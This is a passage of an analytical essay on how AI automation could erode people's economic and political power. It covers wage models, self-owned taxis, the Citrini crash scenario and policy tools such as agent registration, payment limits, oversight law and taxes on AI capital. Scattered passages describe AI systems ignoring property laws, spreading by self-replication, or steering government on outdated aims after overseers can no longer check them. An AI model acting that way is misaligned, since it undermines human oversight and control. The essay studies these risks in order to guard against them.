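A reader replied that this assumes disloyal managers. If owners could get AI managers that were fully devoted to them and as capable as any others, people would keep most of the capital, as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists who wanted only to enrich them. Christiano made much the same point to Critch about the production web.

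Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. This is a good objection if owners plan to check their managers' work, but it doesn't apply if the managers don't need checking. The dispute is therefore about whether such managers will exist and whether owners could recognise them. Owners couldn't yet recognise them reliably, so they would be relying on trust.

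Taxes could protect living standards even if most owners lost control. In year 20 of the illustrative economy, a tax of about 3 per cent of output would double what people consume, while restoring their original share would take about 62 per cent. Preventing poverty would therefore be much easier than restoring people's influence over what the economy makes. The 2026 newsletter *Let them eat Nvidia chips* argues that redistribution is bound to happen unless the change comes overnight. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power. Both predictions, like the plan to tax A-corps, assume that voters would keep their influence over governments.

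Taxes would matter even if humans owned the whole economy, because most people own very little. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that AI would freeze today's inequalities. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all savings grow at the same rate. After hundredfold growth, someone who started with $1 million would still be 1,000 times richer than someone who started with $1,000. People who started with nothing would still have nothing, so many could go hungry even if humans owned every machine.

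Such an arrangement might not last, because those left out would have good reason to change the property laws, and powerful AI systems might ignore those laws. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to expect AI with fantastic abilities to remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Shares are valuable only as long as courts and police will enforce the owner's claim. Ownership would give people a strong starting position, but they would need political power to keep it.

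Another of Millidge's readers agreed that people will probably lose their dominance but thought this need not be bad. On this view, AI systems may come to deserve a share of the future, as human children do, and people could grow richer in the meantime. Millidge suspects that a minor rich person today lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. But the lord's descendants kept their legal rights and could take up other work. People who lost their economic importance would be safe only if whoever replaced them cared about them.

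### Taxis that own themselves

A more hopeful scenario removes owners and leaves people as customers. The software developer Mike Hearn described it as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* A passenger's phone broadcasts a journey, and driverless taxis send offers based on their distance, fuel and software. The passenger, or the phone, chooses one by price, record and comfort. The taxi pays for its own fuel, insurance and repairs, probably in a digital currency. It has no shareholders, so its programmers can set it to keep only a small reserve and pass the remaining savings on to passengers.

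The taxis also adjust their own numbers to demand, which Pohl's factories had no mechanism to do. When demand is high, several taxis can pool their spare earnings and order a new one from a factory. The new taxi then repays them with part of its income. When demand falls, taxis can park for a while or move to another city, and those that run out of money go to salvage.

Hoffmann and Dahlinger (2019), in *How capitalism abolishes itself in the digital era*, use taxis to explore what would happen if businesses like this spread, creating what they call a robo-economic system. In their scenario, most of the profit reaches customers through lower prices, rather than enriching only the owners of the machines, as people often fear. They think the system could reconcile socialism with liberalism, because there would be less private property and markets would be more competitive. They also acknowledge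 that the scenario is very futuristic and that most of its assumptions are open to challenge.

Driverless taxis are already a reality, according to IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen. But David Bailey, an expert on the car industry, told the BBC that large fleets would outcompete taxis that own themselves, because fleets can buy and run vehicles more cheaply. Suppose a ride costs $8 to provide, and a self-owned taxi charges $8.20. A fleet with the same costs that wants a $2 profit has to charge $10 and loses the customer. If the fleet's size cuts its costs to $6, it can undercut the self-owned taxi by charging $8 and still make $2.

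Even then, the self-owned taxis would be useful, because the fleet could not charge much more than $8.20 without losing passengers to them. A few could keep fares down across a city if they could survive on the rides the fleet left them. Hearn expected companies such as Google and Uber to dominate, and saw his idea partly as a reaction against that.

Lower fares also do little for someone with no income. In the scenario, the money that was the shareholder's profit and the driver's wage goes to passengers through lower fares. People who take many taxis gain the most, while a former driver needs another source of income to benefit.

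The programmers would set the aims of such a business at first, but it is unclear who would set them later. Hearn hopes the programmers will make the taxi "the most moral, socially minded capitalist possible", but someone else could write a greedier version. He also wants each taxi to hire programmers to improve its software, and to test each update on half of its rides before deciding whether to keep it. If the taxi selects updates by earnings, it will tend to keep those that raise fares, unless the low-profit rule is in a part of the software that updates cannot change.

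The problem gets worse because the taxis can order new ones. Suppose a generous taxi needs ten years to save for a new one, while a greedy taxi needs five. If none wear out, after 20 years one generous taxi has become four and one greedy taxi has become 16. Passengers could prevent this by choosing the cheaper taxis, but only while there were enough of them. Millidge worries about the same kind of selection in AI systems generally, because the systems best at copying themselves tend to spread in a large and varied population.

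A low-profit rule also doesn't determine whom the taxi serves. If automated companies offered more to move their parcels than people offered for rides, a taxi that took the best offer would carry parcels and leave people at the kerb, even if it charged only what it needed. With no owner, nobody could tell it to carry people instead. A city could keep that power by licensing the taxis for a few years at a time and requiring the city's approval for any change to their rules.

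## What would happen to workers and wages?

A driver replaced by a self-owned taxi loses both an income and an occupation. Two American novels treat these losses separately. In one, people have enough to live on but nothing useful to do. In the other, how people fare depends on who owns the machines that replaced them.

### *Player Piano* and *Manna*

Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is set ten years after a third world war, during which American engineers learned to run factories with only a few workers. Machines now do most jobs. In the town of Ilium, New York, the engineers and managers live on one side of a river, and almost everyone else lives on the other side in mass-produced houses. Among them is Rudy Hertz, a machinist so skilled that engineers recorded his movements, which the machines now repeat without him. Vonnegut had worked at General Electric, where he saw a computer-operated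 machine cutting parts for turbines. He thought it made perfect sense to let the machine decide, but he felt sorry for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, the townspeople revolt and destroy useful machines along with the rest. Then, with the army surrounding the town, they start repairing the machines that replaced them. They do this of their own accord because they badly want to be useful, and a larger allowance would not have changed that. Many pensioners are content without a job, but most of them had a full working life first.

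In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software replaces the managers before the workers. A fast-food restaurant in North Carolina installs a program that tells employees through a headset what to do next. Similar systems spread through the service industry, and workers can no longer be promoted because software does the managers' jobs. (Luna also directs the staff at Andon Market, but the clerk there could ignore its requests.) Robots with better vision then replace the workers too.

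The narrator ends up in cramped government housing for unemployed people, who are fed but have little hope of leaving. He escapes because his father bought shares in the Australia Project, a society where machines also do the work but everyone has a claim on what the machines make. The technology is similar in both places, so the main difference is who owns it. Shared ownership gives the Australians an income, but they also accept computer implants and give up much of their privacy, which leaves some doubt about how much control they have.

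### Why automation has usually raised wages

Suppose an accountant spends six hours preparing a client's figures and two hours giving advice. Software that prepares the figures lets her advise four clients a day instead of one, so she can earn more. But if clients want no more advice than before, three in four accountants have to find other work. Wages have usually risen because there was plenty of other work that machines couldn't do, and because investment kept giving workers more and better equipment.

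Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out when this would stop. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do. Their model divides work into many small tasks, all of which contribute to the final product. People can do any task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. People earn more than machines as long as they are the scarcer of the two:

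K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital (machines, including computers), L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With four units of capital per worker, the limit is 80 per cent. In one version of the model, with one worker and K = 4, output and the wage up to that limit are:

Y = 1 / [Φ² / 4 + (1 − Φ)²]  and  w = [Y(1 − Φ)]²

The table shows the results. The labour share is the part of income that goes to pay for work.

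| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

Workers gain at first, because they can leave routine tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do about 55 per cent of all tasks, wages start to fall, because labour is plentiful in the few tasks that still need people. Wages are lowest when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks.

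Investment raises wages. If the economy had nine units of capital per worker when machines could do 80 per cent of tasks, the wage would be 3.24 instead of 1.00. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) therefore describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation moves faster, wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In both cases the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, while the wage stays about 64 per cent below its starting level, by their formula. In the fourth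 version, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

Other assumptions change the outlook. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages can peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If society reserves enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slower automation could also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing part of its potential output.

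### Wages limited by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that once AI could do all work, given enough computing power, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour. If the computing needed to replace an hour of her work costs $500, software won't replace her. If that cost falls to $15, she can charge at most $15 for the same work. But she may also be good at calming angry clients, which would take $25 of computing an hour to reproduce, so she moves to that work and earns up to $25. In Restrepo's model, her wage would settle at the value of what the computing needed for her most demanding task could produce elsewhere. It wouldn't fall to zero, because a computer that replaces her can't do anything else at the same time.

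Some work might stay with people permanently. Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is an example of the first, and hospitality and the arts are examples of the second. In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their pay cannot rise above the cost of replacing them with AI. If total wages stayed at 60 while output grew from 100 to 1,000, wages would fall from 60 per cent of output to 6 per cent, and most of the rest would go to the owners of computing power.

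Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the fall in wages that Korinek and Suh describe, because the two models start from different places. Restrepo's earlier economy has no computing power, and production depends only on people. It corresponds to the first row of the table, where the wage is 1.00, the same as under full automation. Korinek and Suh describe a fall from the higher wage that workers earn today with the help of machines, which Restrepo's result doesn't guarantee.

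The zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that people own the land as well as their labour, so their combined income from the two would still rise. This does little for people who rent, because they don't own the land that would bring in the extra income.

The effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Some workers then suddenly lose much of their pay, while those whose skills are still needed earn large premiums.

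Restrepo cites estimates that put the combined capacity of existing computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so people should be hard to replace for a long time if software needs as much computing as a brain does. It may need far less for tasks such as keeping accounts, which don't require imitating a brain. Flight (2026) argues in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computing required grows with the square of a task's complexity, which would protect people who do complex work.

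Restrepo ends with Vonnegut's problem. He argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in an economy run by AGI, "we would not be missed."

### A decline built into the equations

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, presents a formula for the loss of human economic power. It defines that power as people's share of all income from labour, including what the work of AI systems earns:

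P = w_h L_h / (w_h L_h + w_A L_A)

Here *w* is the wage and *L* is the share of work done, for humans (*h*) and AI systems (*A*). As AI does more of the work, P falls from 1 towards 0. But the model gets this result by assuming that the human wage falls exponentially:

w_h = w₀ e^(−λ L_A)

The constant λ sets the speed of the fall, and Stiefenhofer does not estimate it from data. If AI does half the work and the two wage scales are equal, people keep 61 per cent of their economic power when λ is 1 and 8 per cent when it is 5. P would fall even if wages stayed constant, because the model also assumes that every increase in AI's share of the work reduces people's share by the same amount.

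Stiefenhofer argues that wages go to zero as firms stop employing people, but the paper's standard production function implies the opposite. In it, the wage is proportional to L^(β−1), where L is employment and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5 and employment falls to a quarter of its former level, the wage doubles because workers become scarcer. The function also multiplies labour by capital, so an economy without people would produce nothing. Restrepo shows how AGI would make labour and capital add instead, which lets output grow without more human work. People may well lose economic power as Stiefenhofer describes, but these equations only illustrate the claim.

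### The Citrini scenario

Stiefenhofer also warns that firms might produce more and more while fewer people could afford to buy what they made. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, turned this idea into a detailed story written as an investment memo from June 2028. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, companies find that AI agents can do much of their office work. A typical company cuts staff spending from $100 million to $70 million and raises AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Profits rise at first. But office workers account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so sales fall when they lose their jobs or fear losing them. Companies respond by cutting more staff and buying more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down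 pay for those who already did such work.

The trouble then spreads to credit. Companies stop paying for software that AI can write, and software firms default on loans from private investment funds. Some of that money came from life insurers, so ordinary people's savings are at risk. Next, investors start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even careful borrowers took out loans assuming they would keep their salaries. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years.

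On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow 1.7 per cent. *Stock Market Update* lists falls of 7.2 per cent for American Express and 8.9 per cent for the investment firm KKR, both in industries that suffer in the story. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip partly caused by fiction. But there were other causes that day. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) points to President Trump's decision to raise a new tariff from 10 to 15 per cent. IBM fell 13.1 per cent after news that Claude could modernise software written in the old programming language COBOL. KKR's industry was already under pressure because another fund manager had restricted withdrawals.

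### Would spending collapse?

The large trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that the money companies save on wages stays in the economy. Companies cut prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or make larger profits, which are invested, spent or paid in tax.

In Citrini's example, the staff lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company keeps $15 million. Suppose the staff would have spent $27 million of their lost pay. If the suppliers spend all their gain and the company's owners spend or invest half of theirs, total spending falls by $4.5 million. If the owners spend or invest all of theirs too, total spending rises by $3 million. A slump is possible but depends on the suppliers and owners holding on to much of their gains.

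In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman adds that the losers could cause a recession if heavy debts forced them to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of this. Debt is central to the second half of Citrini's story, so he and Citrini disagree partly about how much the losers would owe and how quickly their incomes would fall.

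Governments and central banks could also step in. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a model in which AI leads to a slump if policy doesn't react, because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners and wages adjust slowly. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, and Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, both argue that economists know how to deal with a shortage of demand. Citrini replies that taxes on wages would bring in less just as more people needed help. Even so, the scenario would happen only if several things went wrong together, and a long failure of policy is one of the least likely.

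Citadel Securities also argues that output can't surge while demand collapses, because national accounts record a buyer for everything an economy produces. This is a fair objection to Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that supposedly never circulates, though its scenario later includes a recession. But the buyer could be a company building data centres, so the accounts would balance even if households bought a smaller share.

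A long period of weak wages is more plausible than a sudden crash. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who coined the term, thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s.

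Many economists who reject Citrini's account of demand still worry about jobs. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". The statement, as quoted by Fortune (2026), names large-scale job displacement among the possible risks. Axios lists two critics of the Citrini scenario, Krugman and Tyler Cowen, among the signatories.

### What the employment figures show

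When Citadel Securities replied to Citrini in February 2026, American unemployment was 4.28 per cent, advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and the share of people who used AI at work every day was fairly stable. None of this looks like the start of mass unemployment. But advertisements don't always lead to hiring, and an 11 per cent rise after a 40 per cent fall, for example, would still leave them a third below their old level.

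The blogger Vivek Haldar contrasts the advertisements with a study of actual employment that gives a much darker picture, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for millions of American workers. They compared age groups in jobs that AI could affect to different degrees, and allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. In the version published in August 2025, since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs was stable or growing.

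This is the strongest sign so far that AI is reducing entry-level hiring, but it isn't proof. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which may have hurt beginners in AI-exposed jobs most. Bivens notes that the job market has weakened for young graduates and for everyone else. If AI is the cause, the drop in entry-level hiring could lead to the shortage of skilled workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

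In contrast to the American results, slightly earlier Danish research found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The Danish and American results are compatible, because a loss among the youngest workers can disappear in an average over all workers, and records of people in work provide little information about those whom firms never hired.

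The labour share is even harder to interpret. Citrini puts it at 64 per cent of American output in 1974 and 56 per cent in 2024, so most of the decline came before AI could do office work. Lichtenberg quotes analysts at the Bank of America Institute who wrote in February 2026 that labour income was steadily falling relative to profits, but Bivens finds that the profit share fell as investment in AI increased. The two findings may rest on different periods or measures, and neither isolates the effect of AI.

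Both employment studies also cover chatbots and early coding tools, not the agents of late 2026, which can often finish a day's work on their own. And steady wages are weak evidence about future wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks.

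## Could governments keep control, and by what means?

Taxes and benefits could protect people from falling wages, but only if the government is willing and able to use them. Automation threatens both conditions. A government that gets its money from automated firms has less reason to look after its citizens, and a well-meaning one may be unable to act because the firms have moved abroad or become too important to confront.

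### Why states have needed their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Countries had to build schools to get skilled workers, and had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a willing army. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies within about two generations.

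Even a dictator needs police to turn up for work and obey orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that mistreats the groups it recruits from also risks a coup. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. Software could take over much of this work and might detect a protest before it forms. Governments would also have ordinary reasons to use software, since it can run all night and can't be bribed.

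The need for taxpayers is the easiest to measure. The European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026) puts labour taxes, including social contributions, at 51.5 per cent of the European Union's tax revenue in 2024. Taxes on consumption supplied 26.8 per cent and taxes on capital 21.6 per cent. In the United States, about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (2026), by the economists Korinek and Lockwood.

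### Would automated firms work like oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future automated economy to rentier states, countries that live on oil or minerals. The governments of these countries need roads to export the resource, but better schools would bring in little extra revenue, so many neglect their people. Drago and Laine argue that other governments would have the same incentive if AI companies paid most of the taxes.

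They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, the shift has not begun, according to figures for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Revenue Statistics 2025* (OECD, 2025) reports that taxes on company profits supplied 11.9 per cent of the average member's tax revenue in 2023, slightly less than the year before. In 2024 revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 member countries, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour (OECD, 2025).

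Norway is the obvious counter-example. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and they cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but strong democracies did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. Norway is also a weak test because its government gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil.

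Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists whose work Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much a ruler fears a revolt.

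A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still spend money on them if it fears them. That weakens the argument that governments will neglect people whose taxes they don't need, and it makes it more important whether police and armies are automated. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear too. In a democracy, voters could still dismiss a government that closed their schools, whoever had paid for them. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

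### Governments that are too weak or too slow

The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the people who control AI than about AI itself. In his scenario, governments want growth and fear foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over energy and logistics firms, then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can threaten to withdraw software that a whole country cannot do without. The elite would have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. The growth might not come either, since output could shrink as people stopped learning skills.

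Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The takeover of other industries also depends on rivals having trouble catching up with the leading AI companies. If rivals could catch up easily, a threatened country would switch suppliers.

A government might also lose control because it is always dealing with something more urgent. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a ministry that keeps moving its analysts from long-term risks to the latest crisis. The best forecasters leave because they never get to finish their work. The ministry then depends on AI for advice it can no longer check, and the AI keeps pursuing the values its designers gave it years earlier, even if the public's values have changed.

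In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting AI decisions and minimum budgets for important problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures illustrate the equations and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured how fast a ministry loses its judgement. The description of the ministry is more convincing, and it supports one of Sahoo's remedies, a budget for prevention that politicians cannot divert in a crisis.

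### Registering agents

Governments have several ways to keep control, and the most basic is to know who owns each agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some markets may need credentials, registration and monitoring for the agents that trade in them. A credential is a digitally signed statement from a trusted issuer, which might name an agent's owner or confirm that the agent has passed a test. A seller's software can check the signature immediately and turn away agents that have none. The A-corp's certificate applies the same idea to companies.

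Registration would help against fraud and against agents that nobody admits to owning. It would do little about the production web, whose companies are well known, or about the kitchenware firm, whose owner would gladly register. It would cost honest firms fairly little, though people would lose some privacy if every agent that shopped for them carried their name. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers could ignore the rule until the agent needed a bank, a large shop or some other business that checks for registration.

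The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, and this year's amendments cover registration, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). But the database records systems rather than the individual agents that run on them, so a single entry could cover a million copies of an agent.

### Controlling payments

Nearly every business has to pay somebody, so banks are a natural checkpoint. Under anti-money-laundering rules in most countries, a bank must find out which people own or control a company. If it finds no one, it usually has to record a senior manager instead. A zero-member LLC with no human manager would struggle to pass this check. A company with one passive owner would pass easily, because the bank is looking for a responsible person, not evidence that the person makes decisions.

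A bank could also limit what an agent spends. If an agent may pay out $2,000 a day, a fault that nobody notices for three days costs at most $6,000. The bank could hold larger payments until a person confirms them. These controls would protect a firm from a sudden disaster like Knight Capital's, but not from a slow change of direction in which every payment is small and looks normal. For now, banks and their customers mostly set such limits by contract.

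Payment controls also work only if banks are willing to enforce them. In one version of the production web scenario, the banks automate to keep their customers. Firms could also pay one another in digital currencies, although a firm that owes wages, rent or taxes normally has to exchange some of that currency for ordinary money. Supervising those exchanges would reach firms that still deal with people but not those that trade only with each other.

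### Reserving decisions for people

The EU has written human oversight into law, but the rules do not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties match three of the four tests of control, but they cover only one system at a time and do not determine who sets the aims of the whole institution.

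The main rules of the EU's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

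The list would cover only some of the decisions in an AI-run business. When Mona, the agent in charge of Andon's Stockholm café, chose a barista, it made a decision that would probably count as high-risk. Its choice of suppliers and its decision to accept an event at a loss would not. The list also omits most of the decisions that the kitchenware owner gave up, though it includes hiring.

Article 14 requires that somebody be able to intervene, so a firm could comply for years without anybody doing so. Sahoo would go further and have people deliberate on the most important government decisions themselves, even where AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practise. Decisions would be slower and sometimes worse. This is like paying the kitchenware firm's buyer to place a tenth of the orders by hand, except that no competitor can put a government out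 of business within a year. Governments do have rival governments, though, and the pressure to keep up with them would be greatest in military matters.

### Keeping agents' markets separate

A government could instead let agents trade quickly among themselves but control what passes between their markets and everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of such markets a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

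In one example, two people's agents try to book the same hotel room for the same night. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The agent that gave way can then spend this money on something its owner cares about more. If every user starts with the same amount, a rich person's agent cannot simply outbid everyone. Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, and people without agents could not take part in the bargaining.

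The separate currency also contains losses. Suppose a household may convert $50 a month into agent money and has built up $300 of it when the market collapses. The household could lose all $300, but its agent cannot empty the family's savings account to cover a bad bet. Without a limit on conversion, a crash like the one in May 2010 could spread within minutes to the accounts that people use for rent and food.

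The barrier limits what agents can do, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents must eventually be able to book a real room or order real food. They also stress that no single firm or government decides how permeable the barrier is. If one hotel chain accepts ordinary money directly from agents, it gets their business, and other chains have a reason to follow. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody designs an alternative. The AI Act's "regulatory sandboxes" are supervised places to test new systems, not separate markets.

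### Taxing machines and owning shares in them

Automation can make a country richer while leaving its government with less revenue relative to its obligations. If a government taxes labour income at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 55 per cent reduces revenue from 32 to 31 per cent of income. Total revenue may still rise if the economy grows enough, but the cost of hospitals and schools tends to grow as well.

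Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for the EU in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent, yet the deficit worsens by nearly one percentage point of output if public services keep up with demand. If governments freeze services, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points, but it can still worsen if foreigners own the new machines.

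An oil state usually controls its wells, but the profits of automation may go to lightly taxed owners in another country. Many governments might therefore end up short of money, rather than rich and indifferent to their citizens as the comparison with oil states suggests.

Economists have proposed many new taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists taxes on capital income, large fortunes, robots, AI chips and tokens (the small units of text that language models process). In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood sort such proposals by stage. For the stage when people are still the main consumers, the two favour taxing what people buy, including AI services, and exempting what businesses use. A consumer would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, but a drug company would pay none on the computing it used to design medicines.

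Taxes on consumption stop working if AI systems run their own companies and reinvest nearly everything. Ordinary profit taxes would not help much, because such a company might report little taxable profit. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the capital itself, much as a forester harvests part of a growing wood. If K is the AI system's capital at the start of a year, g its growth factor before tax and τ the tax rate, people receive τgK and the system keeps the rest:

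Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ) g Kₜ

In the simplest version, the best rate for people is 1 − β, where β is the value they place on consumption next year relative to this year. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent. If people care more about evening out consumption over time, the rate rises to about 11 per cent when capital grows by 20 per cent a year. The table shows what people would receive from 1,000 units of capital growing at that speed. The last row shows the rate at which the capital stops growing.

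| Tax rate | Year 1 | Year 11 | Year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 198 | 813 |
| 11% | 132 | 255 | 492 |
| 16.7% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The calculation is useful for choosing a rate, but it assumes that governments can make the AI system pay, which requires the control they are trying to keep. Critch's companies, with their defended factories and dependent customers, could refuse. Waiting until year 21 for the larger harvest also gives the AI system 20 years to become harder to tax.

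Governments could take an early stake in AI companies by buying shares through a fund like Norway's, or by levying an equity tax, an idea *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. If a company handed over 2 per cent of its shares each year, the public would receive a fifth of its profits after ten years. Korinek and Lockwood like such schemes as insurance, because the shares would bring in little if AI disappoints and a great deal if it takes over the economy. Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, but these promises, which policy researchers call windfall clauses, are voluntary.

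Shares give a government control only if they carry votes, and a government with a fifth of the votes can't dismiss a board on its own. A government that depends on dividends also has a reason not to regulate the company that pays them.

Kulveit and colleagues have a more general objection to redistribution. Governments depend on people who pay taxes. If a government taxed machines instead and paid people from the revenue, people would depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. Shares in each person's own name would reduce this dependence, since the government would have to take away property instead of just cutting a payment, but it would still run the courts that protect that property.

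Some of these measures already exist. Many countries tax consumption, several have special taxes on digital services, and Norway's state fund owns shares on a very large scale for its citizens' benefit. A harvesting tax is still a proposal, and the companies it would apply to do not yet exist.

### Rules that firms can leave

Any country that adopts these measures risks losing firms to countries that don't. Drago and Laine argue that a state could fall behind its rivals if it taxed AI companies to fund a basic income, and Carvalho's scenario begins with governments loosening their rules for fear of falling behind. The size of this risk depends on what the rule applies to.

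| What the rule applies to | Example | How a firm can escape |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | A ban on algorithmic entities | Register elsewhere, often within days |
| Data centres and factories | A tax on computing | Build elsewhere, over months or years |
| Customers in the country | A tax on final sales, or the AI Act | Give up those customers |
| Land | A land tax | Sell the land, and the buyer pays |

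Rules based on where a company's customers are look strong today. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and few large companies would give up so many buyers. But the strength of these rules depends on people's share of spending. In the illustrative economy where human consumption falls to 3 per cent of output, a firm that sold mainly to other firms would lose very little by giving up all its human customers. Governments that plan to use market access as leverage should therefore do so early.

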